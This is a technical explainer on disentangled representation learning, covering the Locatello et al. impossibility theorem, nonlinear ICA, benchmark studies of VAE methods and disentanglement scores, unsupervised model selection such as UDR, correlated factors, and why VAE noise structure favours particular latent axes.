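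**Every entry of the Jacobian is non-zero.** Write $G_i$ for steps 1 and 2 applied to factor *i*. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j}=A_{ij}\,\frac{G_j'(u_j)}{G_i'(f_i(\mathbf{u}))}$$

Each $G_i$ rises wherever its factor has positive density, so both slopes are positive almost everywhere. The entry therefore has the same sign as $A_{ij}$, which is never zero.

Suppose the world draws **z** and makes an image from it. A second world draws its factors from the same distribution, applies the inverse of *f*, and makes an image from the result in the same way. The images in both worlds have the same distribution, although the factors of one world are completely entangled with those of the other. Any representation that is perfectly disentangled for one world is therefore entangled for the other, and a method that uses only images receives the same input in both.

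### One point, worked through

Suppose the two factors are an object's horizontal position and its size, each uniform on a scale from 0 to 1. An object in the middle of the frame that is larger than 84% of the others has **u** = (0.5, 0.84). The matrix *A* is a rotation by 45 degrees.

- Uniform factors are their own percentiles, so step 1 changes nothing.
- On the standard bell curve, the 50th percentile is 0 and the 84th is about 0.99.
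- The rotation takes (0, 0.99) to (−0.70, 0.70).
- The percentiles of −0.70 and 0.70 are about 0.24 and 0.76.

So *f*(0.5, 0.84) is about (0.24, 0.76). If the object stays in place but grows until it is larger than 90% of the others, the new pair becomes (0.18, 0.82). Both numbers have changed, although only the size did.

The Jacobian at the starting point is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.55 & -0.91\\ 0.55 & 0.91\end{pmatrix}$$

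Its determinant is 1, because a function that maps the square to itself and keeps the points uniformly distributed must preserve areas.

Traversing one new dimension changes both position and size. If the first new number rises from 0.24 to 0.5 while the second stays at 0.76, the object moves right, from 0.5 to 0.69, and shrinks from the 84th percentile in size to the 69th. Yet over the whole data set, the new numbers are as uniform and independent as position and size.

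### The older result behind the theorem

Locatello and colleagues called their result perhaps unsurprising, because researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) had known something similar for decades. ICA tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as two people's voices from two microphones that each pick up both. If each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and at most one voice follows a bell curve, ICA can recover the voices, but not their order or original volume. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can be any smooth function that has an inverse, which is closer to how a scene becomes a photograph.

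With that much freedom, it is easy to construct independent dimensions. The standard method is named after the French statistician Georges Darmois and dates from the early 1950s. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. The method replaces each person's height with its percentile, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new numbers are independent, and together they determine the exact height and weight. The method works just as well starting with weight.

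Suppose height and weight follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, and consider someone one standard deviation taller than average and of average weight. Starting with height, this person is at the 84th percentile for height and the 23rd for weight given height. Starting with weight, they are at the 50th percentile for weight and the 89th for height given weight. Each pair of percentiles fully describes the person's height and weight, and the two percentiles in a pair are independent across the population, but the two pairs use different factors.

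If independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden sources, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Non-Gaussian sources do not solve the problem, because a suitable function can give a single variable any distribution. The shape of the distribution, which identifies the sources in the linear case, therefore carries no information about them in the nonlinear case.

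Hyvärinen and Pajunen's *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and showed how to construct whole families of them. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure. He adds that their 1999 journal paper also proposed a version with a unique solution, obtained by strongly restricting the mixing function.

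The ambiguity was therefore known before the 2019 theorem. Locatello and colleagues present the theorem's main novelty as an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. In the height and weight example, the first new number depends on height alone, so one entry of the Jacobian is zero. The Jacobian of the 2019 construction has no zero entries, and every factor keeps its original distribution. The theorem also stated the problem in the terms of a field whose leading methods trained models to make their dimensions independent, and both sets of factors meet that requirement perfectly.

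Dai and Wipf independently arrived at nearly the same construction. They convert the factors to normal distributions, rotate them and convert them again, but their last step can give the new factors any distributions. They also note that the construction fails if the decoder can only apply a linear map and a shift, because it cannot undo the two conversions. In that case the problem reduces to linear ICA, whose factors are identifiable up to order and scale.

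Partial labels can also leave the meaning of a dimension ambiguous. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) considers data in which the researcher knows which images share a factor, for instance which photographs show the same car. It shows that such labels do not determine all the remaining factors, even with unlimited data and known distributions. Suppose the other factor is viewing angle, and every angle is equally likely. A model could measure the angle from the front of one car and from the side of another. The angles for each car would still be uniformly distributed and the pictures would still be correct, but 30 degrees would mean a different view for each car. The paper calls this the reference ambiguity.

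### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, which isn't true of bananas and their colour. In a footnote, Locatello and colleagues say they expect a similar result for dependent factors, but they don't prove one. Dependence hardly makes the problem easier, because the height and weight recipe turns dependent factors into independent ones that generate the same data. A method that requires independent dimensions would tend to find those instead of the true factors.

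The theorem also assumes that the factors have a density, which excludes properties with a few separate values, such as shape. Independence can sometimes identify such factors, as the loaded coins show, but not in the synthetic shapes of Higgins and colleagues, where each combination of factor values occurs exactly once. Any shuffling of the images among the combinations gives new "factors" that are still independent.

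More unlabelled data would not help. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the theorem holds even with infinitely many images. Those images can reveal at most their own distribution, which is the same in both of the theorem's worlds. With labels, even a simple method that copies the label of the most similar examples approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

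Locatello and colleagues showed that no unsupervised method can succeed for arbitrary ways of generating images. The most important limit of this result is that it does not rule out success on a particular kind of image, such as photographs of lemons. Real images come from processes with particular structure, and a method may have an inductive bias that happens to favour the true factors over their entangled counterparts. The bias has to suit both the model, so that training settles on a particular solution, and the data, so that this solution is the right one.

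In some 3D printers, for example, one motor moves the print head left and right and another moves it forwards and back. In CoreXY printers, either motor running alone moves the head diagonally. Suppose the two motors' positions are independent and follow the same bell curve. Photographs of the head from above then have the same distribution for both kinds of printer, because one printer's factors are the other's rotated by 45 degrees. A method biased towards left-right and forward-back movement would recover the motors of the first printer and miss those of the second. Nobody could tell from the photographs which printer was in use, but someone who knew the design could choose the right bias. Information about the order of the images or about some of the factors can also help. Experiments are needed to find out whether the usual methods have suitable biases.

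### "But the disentangled solution is still there"

Some readers accept the proof but don't see why it matters. They argue that if a disentangled representation exists, its dimensions are still independent and each still controls one factor, even though an entangled representation fits the data equally well.

The twin contains the same information, so for some purposes it is just as good. It can compress images, generate new ones and give a flexible classifier everything it needs. But the theorem concerns whether anyone can know which of the two a method has found, and someone who wants to name a dimension, or to change a face's age without changing its gender, needs to know that.

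In the coin example, 24 codes use two independent bits and rebuild every face perfectly. If the method were equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of a disentangled code would be one in three, and the researcher would have the same evidence whichever code it produced. With two bell-curve factors, only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the factors separate. If every angle were equally likely, the representation would fall within 10 degrees of one of these about 22% of the time. That might be close enough for many purposes, but reconstructions and tests of independence would look the same at every angle.

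Someone could decode a few faces from code B, notice that the first bit changes both age and gender, and reject the code. That person would be using their knowledge of age and gender as a label. The theorem does not rule out the naming procedure, which has always relied on such knowledge. It does mean that the evidence for a name comes from the person's judgement and not from the unlabelled images.

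## How often do the methods recover the factors, and can anyone tell without labels?

The theorem does not rule out a method whose biases happen to suit the data, and Locatello and colleagues looked for one in the same 2019 paper. They trained six methods on seven data sets, with six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting, and compared all 12,600 resulting models with the true factors. Repeating the work would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

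Four of the data sets already existed: the synthetic shapes of Higgins and colleagues, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (pictures of cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three were variants of the synthetic shapes, with random colours, a noisy background, or patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. Every model had the same network layout and ten latent dimensions, so any difference between two models trained on the same data came from the method, its setting or the seed.

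### What the methods penalise and what the scores measure

Most of the methods try to make the latent dimensions independent, and the usual measure of how far they are from that is total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j}q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here *q(z)* is the joint distribution of the latent values over the whole data set, and *q(z_j)* is the distribution of dimension *j* on its own. Independent dimensions have a total correlation of zero. Two fair bits that always match have a total correlation of 1 bit, and two bell-curve dimensions with a correlation of 0.6 have about 0.32 bits.

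A larger β lowers total correlation only indirectly. Averaged over the data set, the second term of the VAE's loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The rightmost part pushes the dimensions towards independence, because the prior's dimensions are independent. The other part is the information that the latent values carry about the image. A larger β reduces this information too, which makes reconstructions blurrier. Several later methods try to penalise dependence without losing the information.

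- **β-VAE** multiplies the whole term by β.
- **AnnealedVAE** penalises the term for straying from a target, which rises during training so that the network can take up one factor at a time.
- **FactorVAE** penalises total correlation. A second network estimates it by learning to tell real lists of latent values from lists shuffled across images.
- **β-TCVAE** also penalises total correlation, but calculates an estimate directly from each batch of images.
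- **DIP-VAE-I** penalises covariance between the encoder's means.
- **DIP-VAE-II** penalises covariance between the randomly drawn values.

The six scores all need the true factors. One of them is the mutual information gap (MIG), and the others work as follows.

- **BetaVAE score**: hold one factor fixed across pairs of images, let the rest vary, and see how often a simple classifier can tell from the encodings which factor was fixed.
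- **FactorVAE score**: hold one factor fixed across 64 images, find the latent dimension that varied least, and see how reliably that dimension points to the factor.
- **Modularity**: check whether each dimension has information about at most one factor.
- **DCI Disentanglement**: train a predictor for each factor and check whether each dimension matters to only one of them.
- **SAP**: for each factor, take the gap in prediction error between the two most useful single dimensions.

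MIG and SAP penalise a factor that is spread over several dimensions, while Modularity and DCI Disentanglement penalise a dimension that mixes several factors.

### How much depends on the seed

Locatello and colleagues report scores, not a success rate, and there is no agreed score above which a model counts as disentangled. In a regression they fitted, the choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and the method and its regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which limits how far the result of a single run can be trusted.

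If the seed accounts for 41% of the variance in scores, the standard deviation among runs that differ only in their seed is about 64% of the standard deviation across all runs. On Cars3D, a good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good setting. Some methods had higher top scores on particular data sets, but none was consistently ahead. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six settings in advance and acknowledged that a method might have done better with others.

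The scores also disagree with each other. On all the data sets, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores ranked models similarly, and so did MIG and DCI Disentanglement, but Modularity agreed poorly with the rest. In the longer follow-up, Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3D Shapes whose traversals look about equally clean. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI Disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). If researchers publish only one score, their choice of score can therefore determine which model ranks higher.

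The follow-up added an eighth data set, MPI3D, and brought the total to more than 14,000 models. It reached the same conclusions.

### Independent when drawn, correlated when used

With most of the methods, stronger regularisation reduced the total correlation of the randomly drawn latent values, as intended. But people rarely use those values. To sort photographs, feed a classifier or name a dimension, they use the encoder's mean for each dimension, because it does not change from one draw to the next. The total correlation of these means generally rose as regularisation became stronger.

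Noise can account for this. Suppose, for example, that the means of two dimensions each have a variance of 0.2 across the data set and a correlation of 0.9, and that the random draw adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each. The drawn values then have a variance of 1, as the prior requires, and a correlation of only 0.18. Their total correlation is about 0.02 bits, while that of the means is about 1.2 bits. A stronger penalty favors encoders that add more noise, which reduces the correlation the penalty measures without removing the correlation between the means.

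DIP-VAE-I was the exception, as expected, because it penalises the covariance of the means directly. DIP-VAE-II produced nearly uncorrelated means on 3D Shapes but not on the synthetic shapes or MPI3D.

Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the latent values of 10,000 images. This estimate detects only linear correlation, so it can give strong evidence of dependence but can't prove independence. When they measured mutual information between dimensions instead, even DIP-VAE-I showed more dependence as its penalty grew.

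### Little sign of easier learning

One hope for disentangled representations was that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio near 1 meant that 100 examples worked almost as well as 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

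This is weaker evidence against disentanglement than it seems, because few of the models may have been well disentangled, as the paper points out. It also covers only one kind of task. *DAVA* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2023) cites later work in which disentangled representations did speed up learning on abstract reasoning puzzles, as well as two studies that found no benefit when models were tested on combinations of factors unlike those in their training data.

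### Choosing a run without labels

If the seed matters so much, a researcher could train 50 models and keep the best, which is easy with labels but requires some other sign of quality without them.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities available from training without labels, including reconstruction error, divergence from the prior and the total correlation of the sampled latent values, could predict disentanglement scores. Some correlated with the scores on some data sets, but there was no consistent pattern. The team then tried choosing a good setting on a labelled data set and using it on others. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting that scored highest for one seed, trained a model with that setting and another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the chosen setting did at least as well.

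| Where the setting was chosen | 2019 study | Longer follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Two models picked at random would each win about half the time. The 80.7% result shows that settings matter, but it applies only to someone who already has labels for the data set. A researcher with unlabelled photographs of lemons would be in one of the last two rows, at 59% or less. Settings carried over well from the synthetic shapes to the coloured version, a similar data set, but poorly between most other pairs. Even with a good setting, the researcher cannot tell a good seed from a bad one.

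*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) argues that disentangled models can be identified without labels. Its method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), is based on the first line of *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike and every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If disentangled models resemble each other and entangled ones are each entangled differently, then a model that resembles others trained with the same settings but different random seeds is probably disentangled.

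1. Train many models, with several settings and many seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting and different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure how similar every dimension of one model is to every dimension of the other, over the same images. Ignore the sign, because one model may count size upwards and the other downwards.
4. Turn this table of similarities into one number, and give each model the median of its numbers.

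For two models with similarity table *R*, whose entry *R*(*a*, *b*) compares dimension *a* of one with dimension *b* of the other, the number is

$$\frac{1}{d_a+d_b}\left[\sum_{b}\frac{r_a^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)}+\sum_{a}\frac{r_b^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

where *r_a* is the largest entry in column *b*, *r_b* is the largest entry in row *a*, and *d_a* and *d_b* count the informative dimensions of each model. The sums leave out dimensions that hardly differ from the prior. The score is high when each dimension has one strong match in the other model and no weaker ones.

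For example, two models might each have two informative dimensions, with ordinary correlation as the similarity measure. If each dimension of one model perfectly matches a single dimension of the other, every fraction is 1 and so is the score. If the second model's dimensions are the first's rotated by 20 degrees, each dimension's correlations with the other model's two dimensions are 0.94 and 0.34 in absolute value. Each fraction is then 0.88 / 1.28, so the score is 0.69. A 45-degree rotation lowers the score to 0.35.

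Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, 3,600 of which came from the 2019 study. UDR's average rank correlation with four scores that use labels was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Comparing each model with models from all settings raised this to 0.60. The four label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 means that UDR and a label-based score agree on which of two models is better about 69% of the time, and 0.67 means that two label-based scores agree about 74% of the time.

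That result is a substantive answer to the 2019 paper because it comes largely from the same models. UDR was also useful for some later tasks. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of a classifier's predictions, against 0.72 for the labelled scores. With five comparisons per model, UDR had a correlation of 0.51 with the BetaVAE score on the synthetic shapes, and 45 comparisons raised it only to 0.61. But its correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and how similarity was calculated.

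Duan and colleagues also argue that the disagreement is partly due to the labelled scores. A colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and both are reasonable sets of factors. A model does well on a labelled score only if it learns the set used in the labels, whereas it can do well on UDR with any set that the other models also learn. This is a fair criticism of the labelled scores, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular dimension should be called "hue".

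### What agreement between runs can establish

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) separates UDR's reasoning into the assumptions that disentangled representations are alike except for the order and sign of their dimensions, and that entangled ones differ from one another. The theorem supports neither assumption, and both depend on VAEs' bias towards certain axes. Duan and colleagues say they may not hold for other kinds of model.

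UDR measures how strongly a method's biases determine the result, but not whether those biases suit the data. In the example above, a 20-degree rotation between the two models lowered the score to 0.69. If both models had been rotated from the true factors by the same 20 degrees, they would have matched and scored 1, although every dimension would still be a mixture of factors. A method with the wrong bias for a CoreXY printer would likewise be wrong in the same way every time.

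Duan and colleagues list other limits of UDR. It can't pick out one disentangled model among many entangled ones, because no other model would match the disentangled one. It doesn't penalise a model for missing factors, so a model that separates two factors cleanly may outrank one that finds all five with slight mixing. It also assumes that factors vary along a scale, but shape does not.

Estermann and Wattenhofer tested UDR on three data sets and found that its correlation with the labelled scores reversed on a version of MPI3D. A researcher using UDR there would have tended to choose worse models and could not have detected this from the unlabelled data. Estermann and Wattenhofer also cite *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* for the finding that UDR strongly favours models that use few dimensions, because such models resemble each other more easily. They were promoting a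 rival measure, so their comparison is not neutral, but the reversal is a serious problem for anyone using UDR on a new data set.

The PIPE measure needs only one model. It compares images decoded from the encoder's latent values with images decoded after each dimension's value is drawn separately, which breaks any link between the dimensions. If the dimensions are dependent, the second set contains odd-looking pictures. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and the score is 2 × (1 − its accuracy), so an accuracy of 50% scores 1 and 75% scores 0.5.

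PIPE correlated positively with the labelled scores on all three data sets. Estermann and Wattenhofer present a good PIPE score as necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. Code B for the four faces would pass perfectly because its bits are independent. One of the models they show as a success also ignored the objects' shape. PIPE can expose some bad models, but a good score doesn't justify naming the dimensions.

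Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, trained several copies of a VAE with each setting and measured how similarly the decoders' internal activity developed during training. Settings with more similar copies tended to do better on three disentanglement scores that use labels. The rank correlations were between 0.54 and 0.60 with five copies per setting, and between 0.60 and 0.69 with 25. They tested this only on the synthetic shapes. The method ranks settings rather than individual runs, so it can't identify which random seeds gave the best results.

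### When the factors go together

Nearly all of these tests used data in which the factors were independent, because researchers had generated every combination equally often. Factors in real data are rarely independent. For example, tall people tend to have long feet, so someone who wants separate dimensions for height and foot length will find few photographs of tall people with small feet.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, by Träuble and colleagues, proves that if the factors are dependent and the prior's dimensions are independent, a model can match the true distribution of images perfectly only if its representation is entangled. Collecting more examples therefore would not by itself remove the entanglement.

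If each latent dimension corresponded to exactly one factor, the factors the model generates would be independent, because the dimensions are independent under the prior. The model would then generate tall people with tiny feet more often than they occur in the data. To match the data, at least one dimension has to mix height and foot length. So when the factors are dependent, training favours an entangled solution, whereas entangled and disentangled solutions can fit the data equally well when the factors are independent.

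How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly the factors are correlated. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision, using the same six methods as the 2019 study. They chose pairs of factors and sampled the training images so that the two values tended to lie near a line. The parameter σ sets how far the values could stray from the line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They then measured how hard the two factors were to separate in the representation, with higher numbers meaning more mixing.

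| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Synthetic shapes: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the robot arm's two movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

On 3D Shapes, the strongest correlation made the pair more than four times as hard to separate as in uncorrelated data. On the other two data sets the effect was small but in the same direction, partly because those pairs were already harder to separate. At σ = 0.7 the models still separated the factors fairly well.

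When size and angle were strongly correlated, the models typically used one dimension for the direction in which the two changed together and another for departures from that line. Traversals of the second dimension often stayed within the narrow range found in the training data, so size and angle could change only slightly. If every run learns the same two mixed dimensions, the runs will agree and the mixture will look like a success under UDR. Duan and colleagues checked UDR against labels only on data with independent factors.

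One model with mixed dimensions could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data, and the latent values of these combinations continued the pattern of the familiar ones. Changing the uncorrelated factors from those starting points also worked as expected. But the mixing did harm when someone used the representation to predict one factor without letting the other influence the result, as a fairness rule might demand. Stronger correlation between the two factors then led to more unfair predictions.

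### A repair that needs a hundred labels

Träuble and colleagues then asked how many labels it would take to undo the mixing in a model that had already been trained.

1. Collect a few images with known values for the two correlated factors.
2. Use them to train a predictor for each factor, and find the two latent dimensions that matter most to it.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the two factors from those two dimensions.
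4. Replace the two dimensions with the regression's predictions.

On 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2, using 100 labelled images (about 0.02% of the data set) reduced the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it to 0.15. With σ = 0.4, using 100 reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

The same people who couldn't reliably rank 50 unlabelled runs could therefore correct a faulty one with a few hours of labelling. The repaired dimension's name is also better supported than it would be by any traversal, because the dimension has been fitted to measurements of the property. But they have to know which two factors are correlated and be able to measure them. The linear version also failed when the mixture was spread over more than two dimensions, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. Replacing the regression with a small neural network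 helped in those cases.

Weaker information could prevent the problem during training. Models trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labels identifying that factor, often reached a perfect DCI score even on strongly correlated data.

### Labels are not enough if independence is forced

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that even labels for every image don't guarantee that a model recovers the factors if training also requires its dimensions to be independent.

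Suppose separate parts of a representation, *z₁* and *z₂*, encode two correlated attributes, *s₁* and *s₂*. If *z₁* exactly determines *s₁* and *z₂* exactly determines *s₂*, then *z₁* also carries information about *s₂*, and therefore about *z₂*. The mutual information between *z₁* and *z₂* must be at least as large as that between the attributes. Forcing it to zero makes at least one part lose some information about its own attribute.

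Funke and colleagues solved a small example exactly, in which two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and the observations are the attributes plus a little noise. They compared three ways of learning to predict the attributes from the observations, all with full labels, and tested each on data with the same correlation and on data where the attributes are uncorrelated.

| Training | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, no correlation |
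|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels, with independence forced | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels, with independence given each attribute | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With labels only, the best predictor of the first attribute was 0.81 times that attribute's observation plus 0.14 times the second attribute's. The second observation helps cancel noise while the attributes are correlated, but adds error when they no longer are. So even supervised training with a correct label on every example can produce a dimension that partly responds to another attribute.

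The third row requires only that the two parts of the representation be independent once the value of one attribute is known. The paper's example is that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, but this link mostly disappears once wealth is taken into account. In the small example, this rule recovered the attributes exactly, apart from the noise, and changing the correlation didn't change the result.

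They tried the same comparison on celebrity portraits, choosing the photographs so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A classifier trained on labels alone failed to recognise 49% of the rare unsmiling men. Also training for conditional independence reduced the figure to 25%. The method needs labels for attributes with separate values, such as "smiling" or "not smiling", and someone has to decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore.

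*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that some factors in natural data, such as a dog's colour and breed, are not strictly separable. It argues that how much separation is desirable depends on the factors and on what the representation is used for.

### Newer tests

Recent work has moved towards harder data, but it has not overturned the 2019 results. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the penalty on dependence. Instead, it trains a model so that mixing parts of different images' representations still produces valid images. This requirement doesn't penalize correlated factors. On 3D Shapes, its average FactorVAE score was 0.975 with independent factors and between 0.930 and 0.997 when one, two or three pairs were correlated. The DCI score fell from 0.837 to about 0.80.

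These small drops are encouraging, but each condition had only three seeds, and the DCI score with independent factors varied by about 0.1 between runs. The scores also average over all the factors, and Träuble and colleagues found that such averages can miss mixing within the correlated pair. A separate score for that pair would be a stronger test.

*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) uses a test like the one Funke and colleagues proposed. It trains models on several image data sets with correlated attributes, then measures how well they predict one attribute when the correlation stays the same, disappears or reverses. This avoids the disputes over disentanglement scores, because a dimension that also relies on a second attribute will produce errors once the correlation changes. But the test needs labels for the predicted attribute,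 so researchers can't use it to choose among runs without labels.

Benchmarks have also begun to cover video, sound and other sequences. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) assembles six data sets in which several factors vary over time, whereas most earlier work on sequences separated only what stays constant from what changes. It also adds a step after training that automatically matches latent dimensions to meaningful factors, because training alone doesn't name the dimensions. None of these newer studies repeats the 2019 comparison of 50 seeds per setting, so they give no reason to trust a single unlabelled run more than Locatello and colleagues did.

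## Why do variational autoencoders often appear to succeed?

Results vary from seed to seed, but the latent dimensions of VAEs line up with the true factors far more often than arbitrary axes would. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, trained a β-VAE on 3D Shapes with ten seeds and measured an average MIG of 0.60, compared with an average of 0.06 for a plain autoencoder.

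The VAE objective does not explain this difference. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the decoder can undo any rotation of the latent values, so the reconstructions stay the same. The rotation also leaves the divergence from the prior unchanged. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that a rotation changes neither the probability the model assigns to the data nor the lower bound on it that a VAE maximises.

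The impossibility proof allows the encoder's noise to take any shape. In practice, VAEs restrict that shape, which matters a great deal.

### How the noise selects the axes

A VAE draws its noise independently for each latent dimension. With two dimensions, the noise around an image's mean forms an ellipse whose long and short axes lie along the latent axes. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees would tilt the ellipse, but the encoder can only output ellipses aligned with the latent axes, so the reconstructions get worse.

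Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers adopted this restriction to make the computation easier, which is why their title includes "by accident". Their explanation has five steps.

1. **Some dimensions switch off.** Early in training, the dimensions divide into active ones with little noise and passive ones that carry almost pure noise and that the decoder ignores. Only the active ones matter from here on.
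2. **Precision has a budget.** For an active dimension, the penalty for straying from the prior is roughly ½(μ² − ln σ² − 1). At a fixed total penalty, and with the means fixed, the product of the standard deviations is also fixed. Making one dimension more precise therefore means making another noisier.
3. **Noise does more damage in some dimensions than in others.** Let *c_j* be column *j* of the decoder's Jacobian, which lists how much each pixel changes per unit of dimension *j*. Noise in that dimension adds about ‖*c_j*‖²σ_j² to the squared reconstruction error.
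4. **The cheapest arrangement spreads the damage evenly.** With *d* active dimensions, the total satisfies

$$\sum_{j}\lVert c_j\rVert^2\sigma_j^2\;\ge\; d\,\Big(\prod_{j}\lVert c_j\rVert^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d}$$

 and the two sides are equal when every dimension contributes the same amount. Since the product of the σ's is fixed, the lowest possible cost depends only on the product of the column lengths.
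5. **Right angles make that product smallest.** Two columns are the sides of a parallelogram. Rotating the latent space changes the sides but not the area, and the product of the side lengths is smallest when the parallelogram is a rectangle.

Training therefore pushes the decoder's columns towards being at right angles to each other, so that small steps along different latent dimensions change the image in unrelated ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces directions at right angles. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A nonlinear decoder's columns differ from one image to the next, so a VAE does something like PCA separately around each image.

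### A worked example

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent values, *x* and *y*, into three outputs:

$$(x,y)\;\mapsto\;(4x+y,\;\;-3x+y,\;\;5x-y)$$

The squared column lengths are 16 + 9 + 25 = 50 for *x* and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for *y*. If *s* is the fixed product of the two standard deviations, the noise adds an expected squared error of at least 2√(50 × 3) *s*, or about 24.5*s*. The encoder reaches this minimum by making the noise in *y* about four times as large as the noise in *x*, because errors in *y* change the output less.

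If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the outputs without noise are unchanged. But the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible cost rises to about 52.4*s*. Both new dimensions have a large effect on the output, so the encoder can no longer save by encoding an unimportant one less precisely.

The original axes do not quite minimise the loss either. The two columns meet at about 109 degrees. Rotating the axes by about 5 degrees makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the loss to about 23.2*s*. If *x* and *y* were the true factors, training would therefore favour a representation that mixed them slightly.

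The same formula applies to the earlier 20-degree mixture of position and brightness. Suppose the two factors change the picture at right angles, and one unit of position changes it five times as much as one unit of brightness. The mixture then has a noise penalty about 84% higher than the separated version, so VAE training strongly favors the separated version. If the two factors changed the picture equally, the penalty would be the same at every angle.

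Rolínek and colleagues tested the equal case by training a linear β-VAE on points from a square embedded in three dimensions. Four runs produced four arbitrary rotations. They then stretched one side of the square. The table shows their disentanglement scores, which resemble MIG but use prediction accuracy instead of mutual information. The middle column comes from applying the formula above to their set-up.

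| Ratio of the two factors' effects | Extra noise cost of a 45-degree rotation | Score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

They write that even small differences in scale remove the ambiguity, but at a ratio of 1.2 the scores still varied widely between runs. Equal effects may also explain why the first two sliders of the VAE in the study by Ross and colleagues moved shapes diagonally. Moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up, so the noise does little to favor those two directions over the diagonals.

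### Evidence for the explanation

If the restricted noise is responsible, removing the restriction should remove the advantage. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output a tilted ellipse for each image. On the synthetic shapes, its average disentanglement score was 0.12, against 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. They also measured how far each decoder's columns deviated from perpendicular: the deviation was 0.76 for the ordinary β-VAE, 1.73 for the tilted version and 1.86 for a random decoder. Among runs of the same β-VAE with different seeds, those with columns closer to perpendicular tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

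Their theorem is less direct than the experiment because it assumes the rotation and the noise can be adjusted separately for each image, whereas real training adjusts network weights shared by all images. It therefore identifies a pressure towards right angles but does not guarantee that a trained network will reach them.

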